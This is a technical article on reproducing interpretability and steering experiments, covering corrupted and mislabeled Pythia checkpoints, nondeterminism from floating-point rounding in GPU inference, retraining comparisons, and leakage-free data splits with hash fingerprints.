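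The near-copies also affect researchers who only want the final model. Li compared checkpoints by flattening each model's parameters into a vector and computing the cosine similarity between the vectors. The final standard and deduplicated models of generation 2 have a similarity of about 0.43. In generation 4, the standard weights have a similarity above 0.99 with the final deduplicated ones. Anyone who used the generation 4 pair to study how removing duplicates from the training data changes a model would have found almost no effect.

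The deduplicated files may also be mislabeled. After the retraining runs, Li thinks EleutherAI most likely trained `pythia-2.8b-deduped` on the standard Pile, and calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If so, the shards in the standard repository happen to contain a model trained on the standard data, and the retrained suite has no deduplicated model of this size.

Generation 2 (`pythia-2.8b-v0`) is a reasonable substitute for the standard model if a researcher doesn't need checkpoints from before step 1,000. EleutherAI recommends the retrained suite to newcomers, but most of the changes it lists concern other sizes. For the 2.8B model, retraining brought a different implementation of attention and the 11 checkpoints before step 1,000. The older suite's step labels are misleading for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models. Pythia Paths, an unsigned note on the suite's released files, explains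 that these models took half as many steps with batches twice as large, and that EleutherAI doubled the step numbers to match, so `step1000` in those repositories is the checkpoint from step 500.

In a postscript to the 25 February 2026 post, Li writes that EleutherAI is fixing the corrupt files. On 6 March a user opened an issue in EleutherAI's GitHub repository about 2.8B checkpoints that were the same from step 0 to "6300". (Pythia has no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the number is probably a slip.) The repair has not been confirmed as complete, so anyone who uses the standard 2.8B model should test the files they have.

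### The distinct-digest check

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, caught the same fault by checking that no two checkpoints from one model's training run had the same digest. Training keeps changing the weights, so two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart should never match. The study follows six Pythia sizes through eight checkpoints each, and Xun computed digests for all 48 before using any of them. The 2.8B model failed the check, so Xun set it aside, discarded the records that included it, and switched to another revision with a pinned commit.

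The published results give some reassurance about the replacement. The 2.8B model's own output gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a score that rises from 0.534 at step 1,000 to 0.968 at the end, where 0.5 is chance. Identical checkpoints couldn't have produced that rise. The study's probes wouldn't have revealed identical checkpoints, because they are almost perfect from step 1,000 onwards at every size, as they would be on copies of a trained model. Xun calls the replacement a verified healthy revision but doesn't name its repository, so the 2.8B results could come from either the older training run or the retrained one.

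Xun's account of the fault cites Li's for the details but is less precise on two points, where Li's is the better guide. Xun describes the safetensors and `.bin` files as byte-for-byte clones, but files in different formats can't be identical byte for byte, even if they hold equal weights. Xun also describes corruption in mirrors, whereas the repositories in Li's table belong to EleutherAI.

The rule catches the single-file clones because they are the same at every step. It would miss the shards because they change from one step to the next, as the checkpoints of the deduplicated run should. To catch the shards, a researcher also has to compare digests between the two runs at each step.

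The rule can also raise false alarms at the beginning of training. Two runs may start from the same random weights, so their step 0 checkpoints can match even if both are labeled correctly. (The two generation 2 models still have a similarity of 0.993 at step 1,000, so they probably did start from the same weights.) Steps 0 and 1 of one run can also match if the learning rate starts at zero or the software skips the first update.

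### Why the usual checks miss it

When software loads a model, it checks that the tensors have the names and shapes the configuration calls for. A clone passes this check because every checkpoint of one model has the same names and shapes. File size doesn't reveal a clone either, because it follows from the shapes and the number format. EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* and *pythia-2.8b-v0* both list a `model.safetensors` of 5.68 GB, although Li found a fault in only one of them.

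If a checkpoint labeled step 0 writes fluent English, it may be a clone of the final model, so a researcher who tries a few prompts and hopes for sensible text can mistake the error for a pass. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, which for Pythia-2.8B has 50,304 entries, so its average loss should be close to $\ln 50{,}304 \approx 10.8$. Measuring the loss at step 0 takes a minute and would have exposed the single-file clones, but not the shards, whose step 0 really is untrained.

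Matching the official digest doesn't help either, because here the official file was wrong. Agreement between formats can mislead in the same way. EleutherAI's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, the commit that put `model.safetensors` on the 2.8B `main` branch, lists an automatic conversion program as co-author. A converter copies whatever it receives, so if the source file is wrong, the new file will match it and contain the same error. The commit also records a SHA-256 digest, beginning `ab496f1c`, which a reader with an old download can use to check whether they have the file from before any repair.

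### The 14M and 31M models

EleutherAI later added two smaller models, with 14 and 31 million parameters, because interpretability researchers had asked for them. EleutherAI now states in both *Pythia-14M* and *Pythia-31M* that the repository held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile until 27 February 2026. It moved those models to new repositories whose names end in `-deduped` and replaced them with correctly trained standard models.

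Code that loads `EleutherAI/pythia-14m` without specifying a commit therefore gets a different model today than it did in January 2026. Results in older papers that name only the repository came from the deduplicated model, regardless of how the papers describe the training data.

The mistake also affected PolyPythias, a study of random seeds. To measure how much results vary between runs, researchers used the original model as seed 0 and trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, changing the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. According to Pythia Paths, the archived evaluations of seed 0 at 14M and 31M point to commits that are now in the deduplicated repositories, while seeds 1 to 9 used the standard Pile. At those sizes, a difference between seed 0 and the others could therefore come from the data as well as the seed. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection on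 the Hub is consistent with this, since it lists `pythia-14m-deduped` beside the nine 14M seeds.

The mix-up's effect on the published comparisons is unknown. The simplest remedy is to drop seed 0 at these two sizes, which leaves nine comparable runs. A researcher who wants all ten can rerun the evaluation with the corrected seed 0.

Anyone can trace this error because the evaluation files recorded the model's commit. Pythia Paths found no such record for the 70M deduplicated model. That model's official directory of zero-shot evaluations covers 27 checkpoints and gives only branch names, so if one of those branches has changed, no one can tell from the files which weights produced the scores.

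Old labels also remain in other places after a correction. EleutherAI still wrote on the card for *Pythia-14M-deduped*, the model it had moved, that no standard version existed. The *pythia-31m* from Analytics Club at ETH Zürich is a 32-bit copy of the official model from before the correction, with the standard Pile as its data tag. If the copy is faithful, it holds the deduplicated model. A team that compared it with today's official `pythia-31m` would find a mismatch and might blame the copy, even though the change was in the official repository.

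### When `main` and the final step disagree

EleutherAI states on its model cards that the `step143000` branch corresponds exactly to `main`, but for a long time some models had no such branch. In the forum thread *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, yumpus listed nine models without one, including both versions of the 2.8B, along with eleven other missing checkpoints. EleutherAI's reply covers the eleven but doesn't mention the final-step branches. Missing files are at least easy to notice, because the loading code stops.

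Where both branches exist, they may still differ. Pythia Paths compared the branches for the 70M deduplicated model and found that the PyTorch files had the same digest but the safetensors files did not. The difference may well be harmless, for instance if someone converted the two branches at different times and only the headers differ. But the 2.8B repository shows that two formats can also hold different models. File digests can't show which explanation is right, whereas comparing the tensors would.

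### A test for each kind of error

Much of this checking needs no large download. All 154 checkpoints of the 2.8B model take up about 875 GB in one file format, but a script can first collect the file digests that the Hub lists for every branch. Two steps that share a file digest have identical weights. Files with different digests can also contain identical weights, so a few checkpoints are worth downloading to compare their tensors.

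| What is wrong | Where it happened | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps hold the same weights | Standard 2.8B, generations 3 to 5 | Require a distinct tensor digest for every step of a run |
| A checkpoint comes from another run | Shards in `pythia-2.8b` | Compare digests between runs at the same step, ignoring the earliest steps |
| The weights are nearly those of another run | Standard 2.8B, generation 4 | Compute the cosine similarity and judge it against two sound runs at the same step |
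| Formats within one revision disagree | `pythia-2.8b` | Compare the tensors in each format |
| `main` may not be the final step | 70M deduplicated | Compare the tensors on the two branches |
| A repository name now leads to another model | 14M and 31M | Compare the commit and digest with those recorded at the time of the experiment |
| The training data were not as stated | 14M and 31M before the correction; possibly `pythia-2.8b-deduped` | Check the developer's training records, or resume training from step 0 on each candidate data set |

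## Why the same weights can give different numbers

A team with verified weights can still get different activations from those the original experimenter got. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. That order depends on the hardware, the software and how many prompts the model processes at once.

### Addition in a different order

A bfloat16 number has 8 significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 the format can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. Therefore

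$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

More digits make rounding errors smaller but don't remove them. In the 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 still gives 16,777,216. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders gives the same 32-bit result, but in bfloat16 one order gives 1.0078 and the other gives 1.

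Graphics processors usually add in 32-bit precision even when a layer's inputs and outputs are in bfloat16, so the order of addition changes the total only slightly. But the processor then rounds the total to bfloat16. If two totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, a difference in the seventh digit grows to up to 0.8%, and this larger difference is passed to the next layer.

### What changes the order

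In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a typical matrix multiplication computes each output number by adding 4,096 products. A graphics processor has many cores, and the small program that carries out each operation, called a kernel, determines how they divide the sum.

A language model's forward pass (the computation from input to output) normally contains no additions whose order depends on which processor core finishes first, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gives the same bits every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that it is therefore mostly wrong to blame varying results on cores finishing in an unpredictable order and the processor adding their results as they arrive, as many people do. Yuan and colleagues describe the order of additions as depending on thread scheduling,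 but their experiments don't contradict this argument, because they changed the batch size and the hardware between runs.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is the batch size, the number of prompts that the model processes together. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but some cores would be idle when it is small, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts. A prompt can therefore get different activations when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch of 32. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it, so the results look random to any one user.

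Caching can change how attention, the operation that mixes in information from other tokens, groups its additions. Software often caches intermediate results for tokens it has already processed. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, it needs four blocks for the same 128 tokens, so the additions are grouped differently. Switching to another attention implementation can also change the grouping.

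The type of graphics processor can change the results because software libraries choose different kernels for different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares seven matrix multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on three NVIDIA processors, the A100, L40S and H100. With NVIDIA's library, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three. Where two processors gave different results, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, by at most about 5 parts in a million of the output's scale.

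When several processors share a sum, each computes a part and the software adds the parts. Two parts give the same total in either order, but with four, the order can change the total. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, token probabilities tended to vary more with four processors than with two.

Ordinary processors have the same problem. In *How large an effect would we have seen?*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) trained classifiers to recognise imagined speech from electrical activity at the scalp. They found that changing only the number of computational threads shifted accuracy by about 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points, and they fixed the number at four for all runs. That shift is smaller than the effect of one question in the invented steering experiment, but it could change which of two closely matched classifiers scores higher.

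A software update can change the kernels too, as can switching between two programs that implement the same model. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports bit-for-bit identical results from a training program and an inference program, but warns that any slight change to either copy of the model code would break the match. An experimenter who extracts activations with a research library and generates answers with a faster program should expect small differences between the two.

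### How a rounding difference changes an answer

Before choosing a token, the model gives every possible token a score called a logit, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it involves no random choice, but rounding can still change which token has the highest probability.

In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs therefore produced different words, and because each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the output could differ as well.

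Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different completions. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 runs. At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

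Long answers have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 configurations, using two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, was tested on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Across the configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, which is less than three problems, and zero in 32-bit. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 0.12 in 32-bit, even though over 90% of the model's bfloat16 answers diverged somewhere, compared with only 2.2% in 32-bit.

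A steering experiment that scores a single answer token is less exposed, because a changed token has no later text to affect. The risk then depends on how close the two answers are. If $m$ is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, and the model chooses only between these two, the probability of the correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

and a small change $\delta$ in the margin changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. That is $0.25\,\delta$ when $p$ is 0.5 but only about $0.01\,\delta$ when $p$ is 0.99. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found much the same pattern when they ran prompts in batches with different companions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The size of the variation was similar for all four models and for processors from NVIDIA and Huawei. They suggest that a single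 run may therefore be enough to estimate how vulnerable a result is, by counting the uncertain tokens.

### Software that fixes the order

An operation is batch-invariant if each prompt's result doesn't depend on the batch size. To achieve this, Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for matrix multiplications of every shape, and in attention it fixed the size of the blocks rather than their number. In its test, generating 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds without these changes, 55 seconds with them, and 42 seconds once the attention kernel was improved.

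Two widely used open-source inference engines (programs that run trained models efficiently for many requests), vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested SGLang by sending prompts 50 times in varying batches. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every prompt produced a single output in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was 34% with two of the three attention kernels and roughly 45–55% with the third. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents the flag that turns the mode on, `--enable-deterministic-inference`, and a built-in test for it.

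Batch invariance is still in beta in vLLM in 2026, and users turn it on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required an NVIDIA H100 or newer, but the current version also supports A100-generation processors and some AMD and Intel hardware. It lists the models developers have tested, including many from the Qwen and Llama 3 families but not Llama 2 or Pythia, which interpretability researchers often use.

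vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees the same results only on the same hardware with the same version of vLLM, so the batch-invariance setting may not give matching results on different machines. Even the guarantee for identical setups needs testing. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested several small models with vLLM's first version of the feature and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. They didn't test the model that the developers had used, and the code has since changed. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes one of vLLM's own tests, which failed intermittently on L4 processors with batch invariance switched on but passed on other hardware.

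Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels whose order of addition depends only on the shapes of the matrices. The kernels use basic 32-bit instructions that round identically on every NVIDIA processor, instead of the faster matrix units, whose internal rounding differs between generations. Each of their seven test multiplications gave the same bits on the A100, L40S and H100. The kernels cover only the model's linear layers, so attention and normalisation could still differ between machines.

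Most steering experiments don't need special kernels. An experimenter who controls the machine can remove the main source of variation by putting the same prompts in the same batches in the same order every time.

### Five checks

A team that gets different numbers from the original experimenter's can look for the cause in five steps.

The team should match and record the type and number of processors, the number format, the attention implementation, the batch size, the order of the prompts, the thread count and the version of every library. Two settings are easy to miss. The first is TF32, a format that recent NVIDIA hardware may use for nominally 32-bit multiplications and that keeps only 10 fraction bits of each input. PyTorch, the library in which most researchers run these models, has a switch for TF32, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it doesn't affect kernels written in Triton,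 a separate programming language. The second is autotuning, in which the software times several kernels and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated autotuning on the same processor, it picked a different configuration for one of nine matrix shapes.

The team should also save the token IDs, because a changed prompt can look like a hardware problem. Llama 3.2's chat template normally inserts a date. In runs that spanned more than one day, Cooper and colleagues saw up to 37.6% of prompts diverge between processors because of the date alone.

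Running the same batch twice on the same machine should give bit-for-bit identical logits. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a random setting such as dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), autotuning, or one of the few operations that add results in whatever order they arrive. Calling `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use deterministic alternatives where they exist and stop with an error where they don't.

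To test the effect of **batch size**, the team runs one prompt alone and then in batches of, say, 8 and 32, padded to the same length. Small differences are normal, but large ones suggest a bug, most often in how the code handles the padding tokens that make short prompts as long as the others. If the model attends to the padding, or the code adds the steering vector at a padding token, the result will depend on the other prompts in the batch.

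**Comparing the activations layer by layer** can help distinguish rounding differences from other causes. Rounding differences usually grow gradually with depth, while a sudden jump at one layer suggests that the two programs do something different there. Aamir and Bin Adil made this comparison with one prompt and got the minimum cosine similarities mentioned earlier, 1.000000 in 32-bit and 0.9757 in bfloat16.

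Cosine similarity makes differences look small. If two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity $s$, the length of their difference, as a fraction of either vector's length, is

$$\sqrt{2(1 - s)}$$

A cosine similarity of 0.9757 corresponds to a relative difference of 22%, and a steering vector may well move the activation by less than that. Even a similarity that rounds to 1.000000 can correspond to a difference of 0.1%, so it is better to report the relative difference as well. The comparison also uses only one prompt and doesn't show whether any answers changed. Rounding errors probably mostly cancel when the experimenter averages over hundreds of contrast pairs, so the team should compare the two steering vectors as well as the individual activations.

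In the invented experiment, the team should compare the final margin on each of the 200 questions, with and without steering, as well as the totals of 80 and 92, because two runs can have the same total and disagree on which questions were correct. If rounding changed a question from right to wrong, its margin should be close to zero in both runs. When a large margin reverses, rounding is an unlikely explanation and the team should go back to the earlier steps.

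### When to demand exact equality

It is reasonable to require exact equality for anything that involves no rounding, such as weight files, token IDs and data sets, and for repeated runs of the same batches on the same machine with the same software. Running the steering code at strength 0 is a useful test. Adding zero changes no number, so the logits should exactly match those of the unmodified model. If they don't, the code is changing something else, such as the number format.

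Across different processors or library versions, the team needs a tolerance, and it should choose one before it compares its results with the published ones. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the habit of loosening a tolerance until a failing test passes, since this can hide real bugs. A better way is to measure the variation. The team can run the selection set with several batch sizes, and on a second type of processor if it has one, and record the largest change in any question's margin. If that change is $\delta$, then on the confirmation set only questions with a margin between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ are likely to switch. Suppose there are four such questions, counting both the steered and the unsteered run. Rounding could then shift the invented effect of 6 points by at most 2. (The largest change in one sample is an estimate, so an occasional question outside the range may switch too.)

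If the possible shift is too large, 32-bit arithmetic will reduce it. Yuan and colleagues say this doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to 32-bit just before use. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across their configurations. Cooper and colleagues' kernels do the conversion inside the multiplication and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

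This overhead matters to a company that serves millions of users, but it is trivial for 200 short questions, each run twice. An experimenter whose model fits in memory at 32-bit therefore has little reason not to use that precision. She could then repeat the final measurement in bfloat16, because an effect that appears in only one format is unlikely to be useful to anyone else.

### Retraining a model from the same data

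Training is much harder to reproduce than inference because rounding differences accumulate as each step builds on the weights from the previous one. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the backward pass of a common attention kernel adds results in whatever order they arrive, unless the experimenter uses a slower version.

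A training run can be repeated exactly on a fixed setup. LMSYS reports that two reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model were identical after it switched to an older attention kernel and set PyTorch, the communication between processors and the training software to deterministic modes. But a team repeating another team's run rarely has the same number of processors.

William Li had this problem in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, which tried to find out which version of the Pile EleutherAI had used to train `pythia-2.8b-deduped`. EleutherAI trained the model on 64 A100 processors, while Li had 8 or 16 processors at a time. Li resumed training from the published step-0 checkpoint, once on the standard Pile and once on the deduplicated one, and measured how far the resulting weights were from EleutherAI's.

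Each training step uses 1,024 text sequences. With 64 processors, each can handle 16 sequences at once. With 8 processors that handle 8 each, the software processes 16 groups in turn, called gradient-accumulation steps, and adds up their gradients before it updates the weights. The last two columns of the table give the distance from the published weights, the square root of the summed squared differences over all parameters.

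| Processors | Sequences per processor | Accumulation steps | Distance, standard Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A40 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 8 A40 | 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A100 | 16 | 8 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
| 16 A40 | 8 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |

The table only partly supports Li's conclusion that accumulation steps made the biggest difference. Going from 16 steps to 8 reduced the distance on the standard Pile by 0.36 when Li doubled the number of processors, but by only 0.03 when Li doubled the sequences per processor. Li never changed the number of accumulation steps alone, so the number of processors or the sequences per processor may account for some of the effect.

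Other changes hardly affected the distance. On the deduplicated Pile, A100 and A40 processors both gave a distance of 3.00, and two attention implementations both gave 3.01. Moving from PyTorch 1.10 with CUDA 11.1 (NVIDIA's software for programming its processors) to PyTorch 1.13 with CUDA 11.7 changed the distance from 3.00 to 2.98. The runs may still have produced different weights, because two models can be equally far from a third and differ from each other.

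As a control, Li retrained the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model, whose training data nobody had questioned.

| Step | Cosine similarity, deduplicated Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile | Distance, standard Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.000000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.999999 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 0.999869 | 3.89 | 5.06 |
| 512 | 0.989679 | 38.11 | 42.33 |
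| 1,000 | 0.932638 | 113.34 | 121.67 |

Even when retrained on the deduplicated Pile, which should be the right data, the model was clearly different from the original after 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the full training run. That data set still gave the closer match from step 32 onwards. The gap between the two data sets grew in absolute terms, as Li says, but shrank as a share of the distance from the original, from 23% at step 128 to 7% at step 1,000. Training for longer therefore wouldn't necessarily make it clearer which data set is right.

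For the 2.8B model, the standard Pile gave the closer match in every comparison, which is the opposite of the result for the control. This is evidence that EleutherAI trained the model on the standard Pile. But a researcher can only use near-matches to rank the data sets they tried, and the ranking can be wrong if the runs differ in some other way.

In Li's shuffling test, at step 128 of the 70M model, a version of the deduplicated Pile shuffled by another method gave a distance of 5.14. This was slightly worse than the 5.06 for the standard Pile, even though the standard Pile was the wrong data set. Turning off the shuffling of individual sequences moved the distance only from 3.89 to 3.93, although Li confirmed that the model was reading different text. Perhaps neither order was EleutherAI's, or perhaps the measure is too crude to identify the right one.

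Li also reports only one run for each combination of settings and data, so nobody can tell how much of the 2.8B model's gaps, which are between 0.2 and 0.3, is due to chance. Retraining the 2.8B model several times on each data set, with small changes such as a different number of accumulation steps, would show whether the gaps are larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

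## Dividing the data and fingerprinting the split

Even with identical weights and arithmetic, the second team can get a different effect if it uses different questions, or uses the same questions for different purposes. The experimenter in the invented example built the vector on a construction set, chose its layer and strength on a separate selection set, and measured the effect on a third, confirmation set.

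### Why one set can't do all three jobs

Anything fitted to a set of examples tends to do better on those examples than on new ones, sometimes much better. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B while it chose between two paths through a small network described in text. The probes that identified individual points on the paths scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the networks they were trained on, and between 0.24 and 0.31 on new families of networks.

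Choosing the layer on the confirmation questions is a subtler problem, because those questions never affect the vector. Suppose the invented experimenter's model has 32 layers and steering is useless at all of them. At each layer, steering changes the outcome on 32 of the 200 questions, as in her results, but each change is as likely to be a loss as an improvement. If she picks a layer in advance, the expected gain is zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ questions. If she tries all 32 layers and keeps the best, the expected gain is about 12 questions, which equals the 6 points she reports.

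This calculation treats the layers as independent. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which reduces the inflation. Questions from one template tend to change together, which increases it, as does trying several strengths at every layer. If she chooses the layer on the selection set, it may still have scored best by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so the expected gain on the confirmation set is zero again. The same applies to any other choice she makes after seeing the scores, such as dropping an awkward question or changing how she scores the answers.

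*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses separate data for training, selection and testing in a study of probes that detect when a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers trained six of the probes on one set of prompts, chose each probe's layer on held-out prompts, and froze the layers before scoring separate benchmarks. The first two sets of prompts came from benchmarks that had also supplied training data for the model under study, so those benchmarks would have been a poor final test.

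Researchers with little data can instead rotate which part they hold out. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) adds a vector for one of nine sentences to a model's activations and tests whether the model can identify the sentence. It uses the layer and strength that gave the finished model its highest accuracy in all three held-out folds, so the choice doesn't depend on one lucky subset. It then applies the same setting to seven earlier checkpoints, which keeps the comparison consistent, but an earlier checkpoint might do better at another layer or strength.

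### Keep related questions together

The experimenter should assign whole templates to each of the three sets, because even different questions share their wording if they come from the same template. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, did this in a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors give in to students. It has 360 misconceptions, each in nine versions that vary the student's confidence and the type of pressure. They put all nine versions of 108 misconceptions in the development set and all versions of the other 252 in the test set. If they had assigned the 3,240 dialogues individually in the same proportions, about 96% of the misconceptions would have had versions in both sets.

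Sometimes it's less obvious which items belong on the same side of the split. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests that are unsafe because of the accompanying photograph. They split the data by the wording of the request, by photograph and by case. A split by wording can leave the same photograph in both the training and test sets.

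This leakage usually raises the score but can also lower it. Zhang and colleagues had one harmless and one harmful request for each of 198 photographs. Splitting by wording puts one request in the training set and the other in the test set, so a probe that has memorised the photograph's training label gets the test request wrong.

Facts can cause a similar problem. If a construction template and a confirmation template both include a question about the capital of Australia, a split by template leaves that fact on both sides. The experimenter can treat templates that share a fact as one group or, if that would produce one enormous group, drop the repeated questions.

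### Different items with identical activations

Even a careful split of the text can leave duplicates among the activations. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned five language models to give either correct answers or plausible wrong ones, and trained probes to tell the two versions apart. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. If a probe could separate these too, it might be detecting fine-tuning in general.

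The control probe's AUC was suspiciously close to 1. (The AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) Zolfaghari had averaged the activations over the tokens of each input, and some short or templated responses gave averages that were bit-for-bit identical. Ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data into five folds and tests on each in turn, put some of these copies in the training folds and others in the test fold. The probe could then classify a test vector correctly because it had been trained on the same vector.

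To fix this, Zolfaghari clustered identical and nearly identical vectors and used GroupKFold, which keeps every member of a group in one fold. The control probe still scored about 0.99 to 1.00, which Zolfaghari interprets as a real trace of fine-tuning. The duplicates therefore can't have added much to the score, but they could have changed the conclusion if the real signal had been weaker. The appendix describes the test for exact equality but not the similarity threshold for near-duplicates, which a second team would need to know.

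Steering experiments can easily produce such duplicates. In a typical language model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same words have the same activations until they diverge. The experimenter can hash every activation vector and look for digests that occur in more than one set. Since batch size can alter the last digits of an activation, she should also search for pairs of vectors with a very small relative difference.

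### Why a random seed doesn't fix the split

Researchers often shuffle their data at random and report the seed, the number that starts the random generator. But the generator picks row positions, and the questions at those positions can change:

- **The row order changes.** If someone sorts the file differently, the same positions hold different questions. The order can even vary without anyone editing the file. A Python program that collects identifiers in a set, for example, may list them in a different order each time it starts.
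- **The source file changes.** Deleting one question moves every later row up by one. The shuffle also depends on the number of rows, so the new split may have little in common with the old one.
- **The library changes.** NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, keeps the output of its older random generator fixed but allows updates to change the output of the newer one.

Zhang and colleagues instead use SHA-256 hashes to assign about 60% of the groups to training, 20% to calibration and 20% to test. The experimenter could do the same by reading the hash of each template's name as a number, dividing it by 100 and using the remainder. Templates with remainders from 0 to 59 would go to construction, 60 to 79 to selection, and 80 to 99 to confirmation. The assignment then doesn't depend on the row order or on which other templates are in the file. However, the proportions will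 only be approximate, and renaming a template can move it to another set.

Whichever method she uses, she should publish the fingerprint along with the list of questions and sets, so that nobody has to regenerate the list.

### Making the fingerprint

1. Give each question an identifier that doesn't depend on its row, such as `t017-q3` for the third question from template 17.
2. Normalise the text and save the result. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look alike but have different bytes. Windows and Linux also mark the ends of lines differently. The Unicode form NFC settles the first difference. (NFKC goes too far, because it turns 10² into 102.) The model should receive the normalised text as well, since its tokenizer may treat the two kinds of "é" differently.
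3. Write every record in the same unambiguous format. If the program simply joins the fields, "t1" and "23" give the same text as "t12" and "3".
4. Sort the records and hash each of the three sets.
5. Hash the whole assignment, a list that pairs every identifier with its set. This gives a single code to publish. It also changes if someone swaps the selection and confirmation sets, which a reader who compares the separate digests without their labels could miss.
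6. At the start of every run, recompute the digests from the data in memory and stop if any of them differs from the published value.

A few lines of Python are enough for steps 3 to 5:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(records):
    lines = sorted(json.dumps(r) for r in records)
    return hashlib.sha256("\n".join(lines).encode()).hexdigest()
```

Each record is a list of text fields. A record for the assignment would hold the identifier and the name of the set, and one for the contents would hold the question, the correct answer and the user's wrong answer. Removing `sorted` makes the digest depend on the order of the records.

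### What one edited question changes

Suppose the experimenter publishes her fingerprints and then corrects a spelling mistake in `t017-q3`, one of the 200 confirmation questions. The correction changes a digest of the contents but not a digest of the identifiers, because the question keeps its identifier. The table shows how this edit and three other changes affect digests of the confirmation set.

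| Change | Identifiers, sorted | Identifiers, in order | Contents, sorted | Contents, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question edited | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Questions put in another order | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Identifiers renamed, text and order kept | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| One template exchanged with the selection set | Different | Different | Different | Different |

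Two teams can compare sorted digests to check whether they have the same set. An ordered digest is useful when they want their results to match to the last digit, since the order determines which prompts share a batch. If it were the only fingerprint, a harmless re-sorting would look like a new split. The experimenter should publish sorted digests of both the identifiers and the contents. If only the content digests differ, someone has edited a question or an answer without changing the split.

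The set's digest doesn't show which of the 200 questions changed, so it's worth also saving a digest for each question, which takes about 13 kilobytes in total. The team can then judge whether the edit matters. At worst, editing one question changes its result from worse under steering to better, or the reverse, which moves the 6-point effect by 1 point. Editing a contrast pair changes the vector, so it could affect all 200 answers, though one pair out of 400 will rarely have much influence.

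The fingerprinted contents should include the labels. In their study of imagined speech, Adeika and Osuagwu found that the class codes in one public data set had changed between releases. Identifiers made only from the participant, session and trial number would have been the same in both releases, even though the labels had changed.

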